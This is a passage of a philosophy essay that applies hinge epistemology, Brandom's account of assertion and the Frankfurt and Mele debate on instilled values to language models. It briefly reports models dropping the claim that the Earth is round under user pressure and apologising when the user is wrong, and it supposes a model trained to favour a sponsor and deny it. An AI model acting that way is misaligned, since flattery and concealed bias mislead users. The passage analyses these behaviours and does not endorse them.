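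On this reading, people can't take up or drop hinges at will, and they don't revise them directly in response to arguments. Hinges can change as people's other beliefs change, as the one about the Moon did. Hinges therefore fit only part of the working definition of commitment. People rely on them and hold on to them under pressure, but reasons can shift them only indirectly.

Philosophers disagree about whether hinges are beliefs, and the answer affects whether their lack of reasons is a fault. Moyal-Sharrock argues that they are ways of acting, which we can put into words as rules, rather than propositions (claims that could be true or false). On her view, my certainty that I have hands consists in typing with them and complaining that they are cold. Coliva's *In Quest of a Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology* (2020) replies that hinges are propositions with the role of rules. They guide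 inquiry the way a picture guides someone assembling a chest of drawers, which it can do only if it has some descriptive content. Moyal-Sharrock thinks that this conflates two uses of a sentence. The same sentence can state a rule in one context and a fact in another, but it can't do both at once, just as you can't check a yardstick while you are using it to measure a table.

Crispin Wright thinks we trust hinges rather than believe them. He argues that this trust can be reasonable without evidence, since nobody could think or act rationally without taking some things for granted. Coliva objects that this looks like a practical reason to act as if hinges were true, which doesn't make them more likely to be true. She thinks hinges are neither reasonable nor unreasonable, although rational inquiry requires them. Pritchard also rejects the comparison with trust, because he thinks our certainty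 is more primitive than an assumption we have agreed to make. Hinges can still count as beliefs in an everyday sense that covers anything a person would sincerely affirm, but not in a narrower sense that ties belief to evidence.

On all of these views, a state that began without reasons can still be a hinge, but not every arbitrary state is one. No one has shown that the slight preference for dogs in some small language models organises anything else. A network's state about the Earth's shape would come closer to being a hinge if changing it also disrupted answers about time zones, eclipses and satellites. Even then, it did not function as a hinge in the conversations where models gave up the claim that the Earth is round when users argued that the models' confidence came from training.

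One author has proposed a different comparison, in which hinges correspond to a network's design and ordinary beliefs to its learned weights. Suppose that a network judges from two photographs whether two children are siblings. Each photograph is a list of n numbers, a or b, and the network computes a score from a table of weights M and a single number c:

score(a, b) = aᵀMb + c

Swapping the photographs changes the score by aᵀ(M − Mᵀ)b, so the order never matters if M equals its mirror image, Mᵀ. A network might learn a symmetrical table from examples, or an engineer might allow only symmetrical tables, which for 1,000-number photographs cuts the adjustable numbers from 1,000,001 to 500,501. Both networks would treat being siblings as mutual. Further training could change that in the network that learned its table but not in the one restricted to symmetrical tables, and on this proposal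 only the restricted network has a hinge.

The comparison captures the idea that some things stay fixed while others vary. It works less well for local hinges, which people learn and can lose. It would also mean that a random seed could never produce a hinge, since the seed affects the weights but not the design. If a hinge is whatever holds the rest of an inquiry in place, a learned state could be one.

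### Answering for what one says

A woman at a station asks a stranger when the last train leaves. He has no idea, but says "11.40" because that time comes to mind first. He has still made a claim, so she can reply that the station closes at eleven, ask how he knows, or blame him if she misses the train.

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) treats this responsibility as part of what an assertion is. To assert something is to commit oneself to what follows from it. Someone who says that a scarf is scarlet is committed to its being red and can't consistently add that it is green. Other people may ask for reasons, and the speaker then has to give some or withdraw the claim. Brandom compares a conversation to a game in which each participant keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't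 know what follows from its squawk or what would count against it.

Brandom also distinguishes being committed to a claim from being entitled to it. The man at the station is committed to there being a train at 11.40, but he isn't entitled to that claim, because he guessed. Chance can therefore undermine someone's entitlement without cancelling the commitment. The man can't answer the stranger's complaint by explaining that he chose the time at random, and she may well think this makes it worse.

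For a language model, then, the seed matters less than whether the model can be answerable at all. Someone who thinks it can might point to an ordinary conversation in which a user asks why the model claimed that a bridge opened in 1932. The model cites a source, finds that the source gives another date, and withdraws the claim. It also keeps track of what follows from its statements well enough to correct a later answer that conflicts with them. If being answerable means taking part competently in such exchanges, a model that does so reliably has a good claim to be answerable. Its claim is weaker if it apologises just as readily when the user is wrong.

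The main opposing argument is that when something goes wrong, people hold someone other than the model responsible. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after a chatbot on the airline's website misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Legal liability doesn't settle who made an assertion, because an airline may also have to pay for a mistaken assertion that one of its clerks made. A stronger objection is that a model with fixed weights and no record of the conversation can withdraw a claim and repeat it to someone else a minute later. A clerk reproached by a passenger may remember the complaint and act differently the next day. The model could still be answerable in a limited way within one conversation, and developers could extend that by giving it a lasting record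 of what it has said and withdrawn.

### Whether a commitment is one's own

A person can rely on a value, defend it and answer for it even if someone else instilled it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a value is the person's own.

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares addicts who have the same craving. One hates it and wants to act on some other desire. Another is glad of it and wants to act on it. Frankfurt thinks that only the second addict makes the craving his own, because he endorses it at a higher level. How either became addicted is irrelevant to this. Frankfurt later added that the endorsement should be wholehearted, meaning that the person is not divided about it.

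In *Autonomous Agents*, Alfred Mele (1995) tests this view with two imaginary philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because over many years she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too and publishes less. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he has experts brainwash her in her sleep and give her Ann's values. Beth wakes up eager to work. When she reflects on her new values, she endorses them as wholeheartedly as Ann endorses hers.

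If present endorsement is enough, Beth's values are as much her own as Ann's are. Mele thinks they are not, at least at first, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to assess and change her own values and left her with ones she cannot simply give up. Frankfurt disagreed. He replied that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for what they then did, since circumstances beyond our control form all of us.

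Mele's condition rules out a certain kind of past but doesn't require any particular one, so it wouldn't automatically exclude a being with no past, such as Swampman. It also doesn't imply that Beth lacks a commitment in the working sense. She turns down holidays to finish a paper, and colleagues who tease her about it don't change her mind. Mele denies only that she is autonomous with respect to the values that explain this behavior.

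### Blind chance and deliberate manipulation

Suppose lightning, rather than the dean's experts, makes exactly the same changes to Beth's brain. If the trouble with the brainwashing was that it bypassed her judgement, the lightning does so just as completely. Derk Pereboom made a similar point in *Living without Free Will* (2001). He replaced the manipulators in his examples with a machine that had come into existence by accident, and thought this did not make the victim any more responsible.

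Intention does make other differences. Beth can blame the dean, whereas nobody is to blame for lightning. The dean may also watch her and order another treatment if her enthusiasm fades, which would make it harder for her to change. And he chose her new values to suit himself, which gives her a specific reason to re-examine them, much as Ernest the minister had reason to ask how his teachers treated dissent. Lightning serves nobody's interests, but it is also no more likely to produce good values than bad ones.

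A network's random starting weights are unlike both versions of Beth's case, because Beth had values and judgement for the intervention to bypass, and an untrained network has neither. Elga's twins are a closer comparison, because they were treated as babies, before they had any opinions about God. If a person's first values were alien because earlier influences shaped them, nobody's values would be their own.

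### Values that developers train in

Developers also give models some dispositions on purpose, such as honesty or a refusal to help with certain crimes. Training a model to be honest doesn't show that its honesty is fake, just as we don't conclude that children's honesty is fake because their parents taught it. As with trained resistance to pressure, the test is whether the honesty extends to situations unlike those in training.

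It is harder to tell whether the honesty is the model's own. Frankfurt's test needs care here, because training that instils a value can also instil the habit of endorsing it. A model's statement that it is glad to be honest may just repeat what developers rewarded. The endorsement would be more informative if the model could explain which considerations support honesty, recognise when they conflict with others, and adjust its conduct accordingly. Even then, the model might have the structure Frankfurt describes without being a person who can be for or against their own desires.

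On Mele's view, it also matters what the training replaced. A network with random starting weights has no values to override. After pretraining, a model can continue text in the voice of an honest person or a liar, but it is doubtful that either voice expresses the model's own values. If neither does, posttraining that makes the model reliably honest is more like an upbringing than like what happened to Beth. Years later, a developer might train the same model to favour a sponsor's products and deny doing so. If the model's honesty had by then become a commitment that it could apply and revise for reasons, the new training would be much more like what the dean did.
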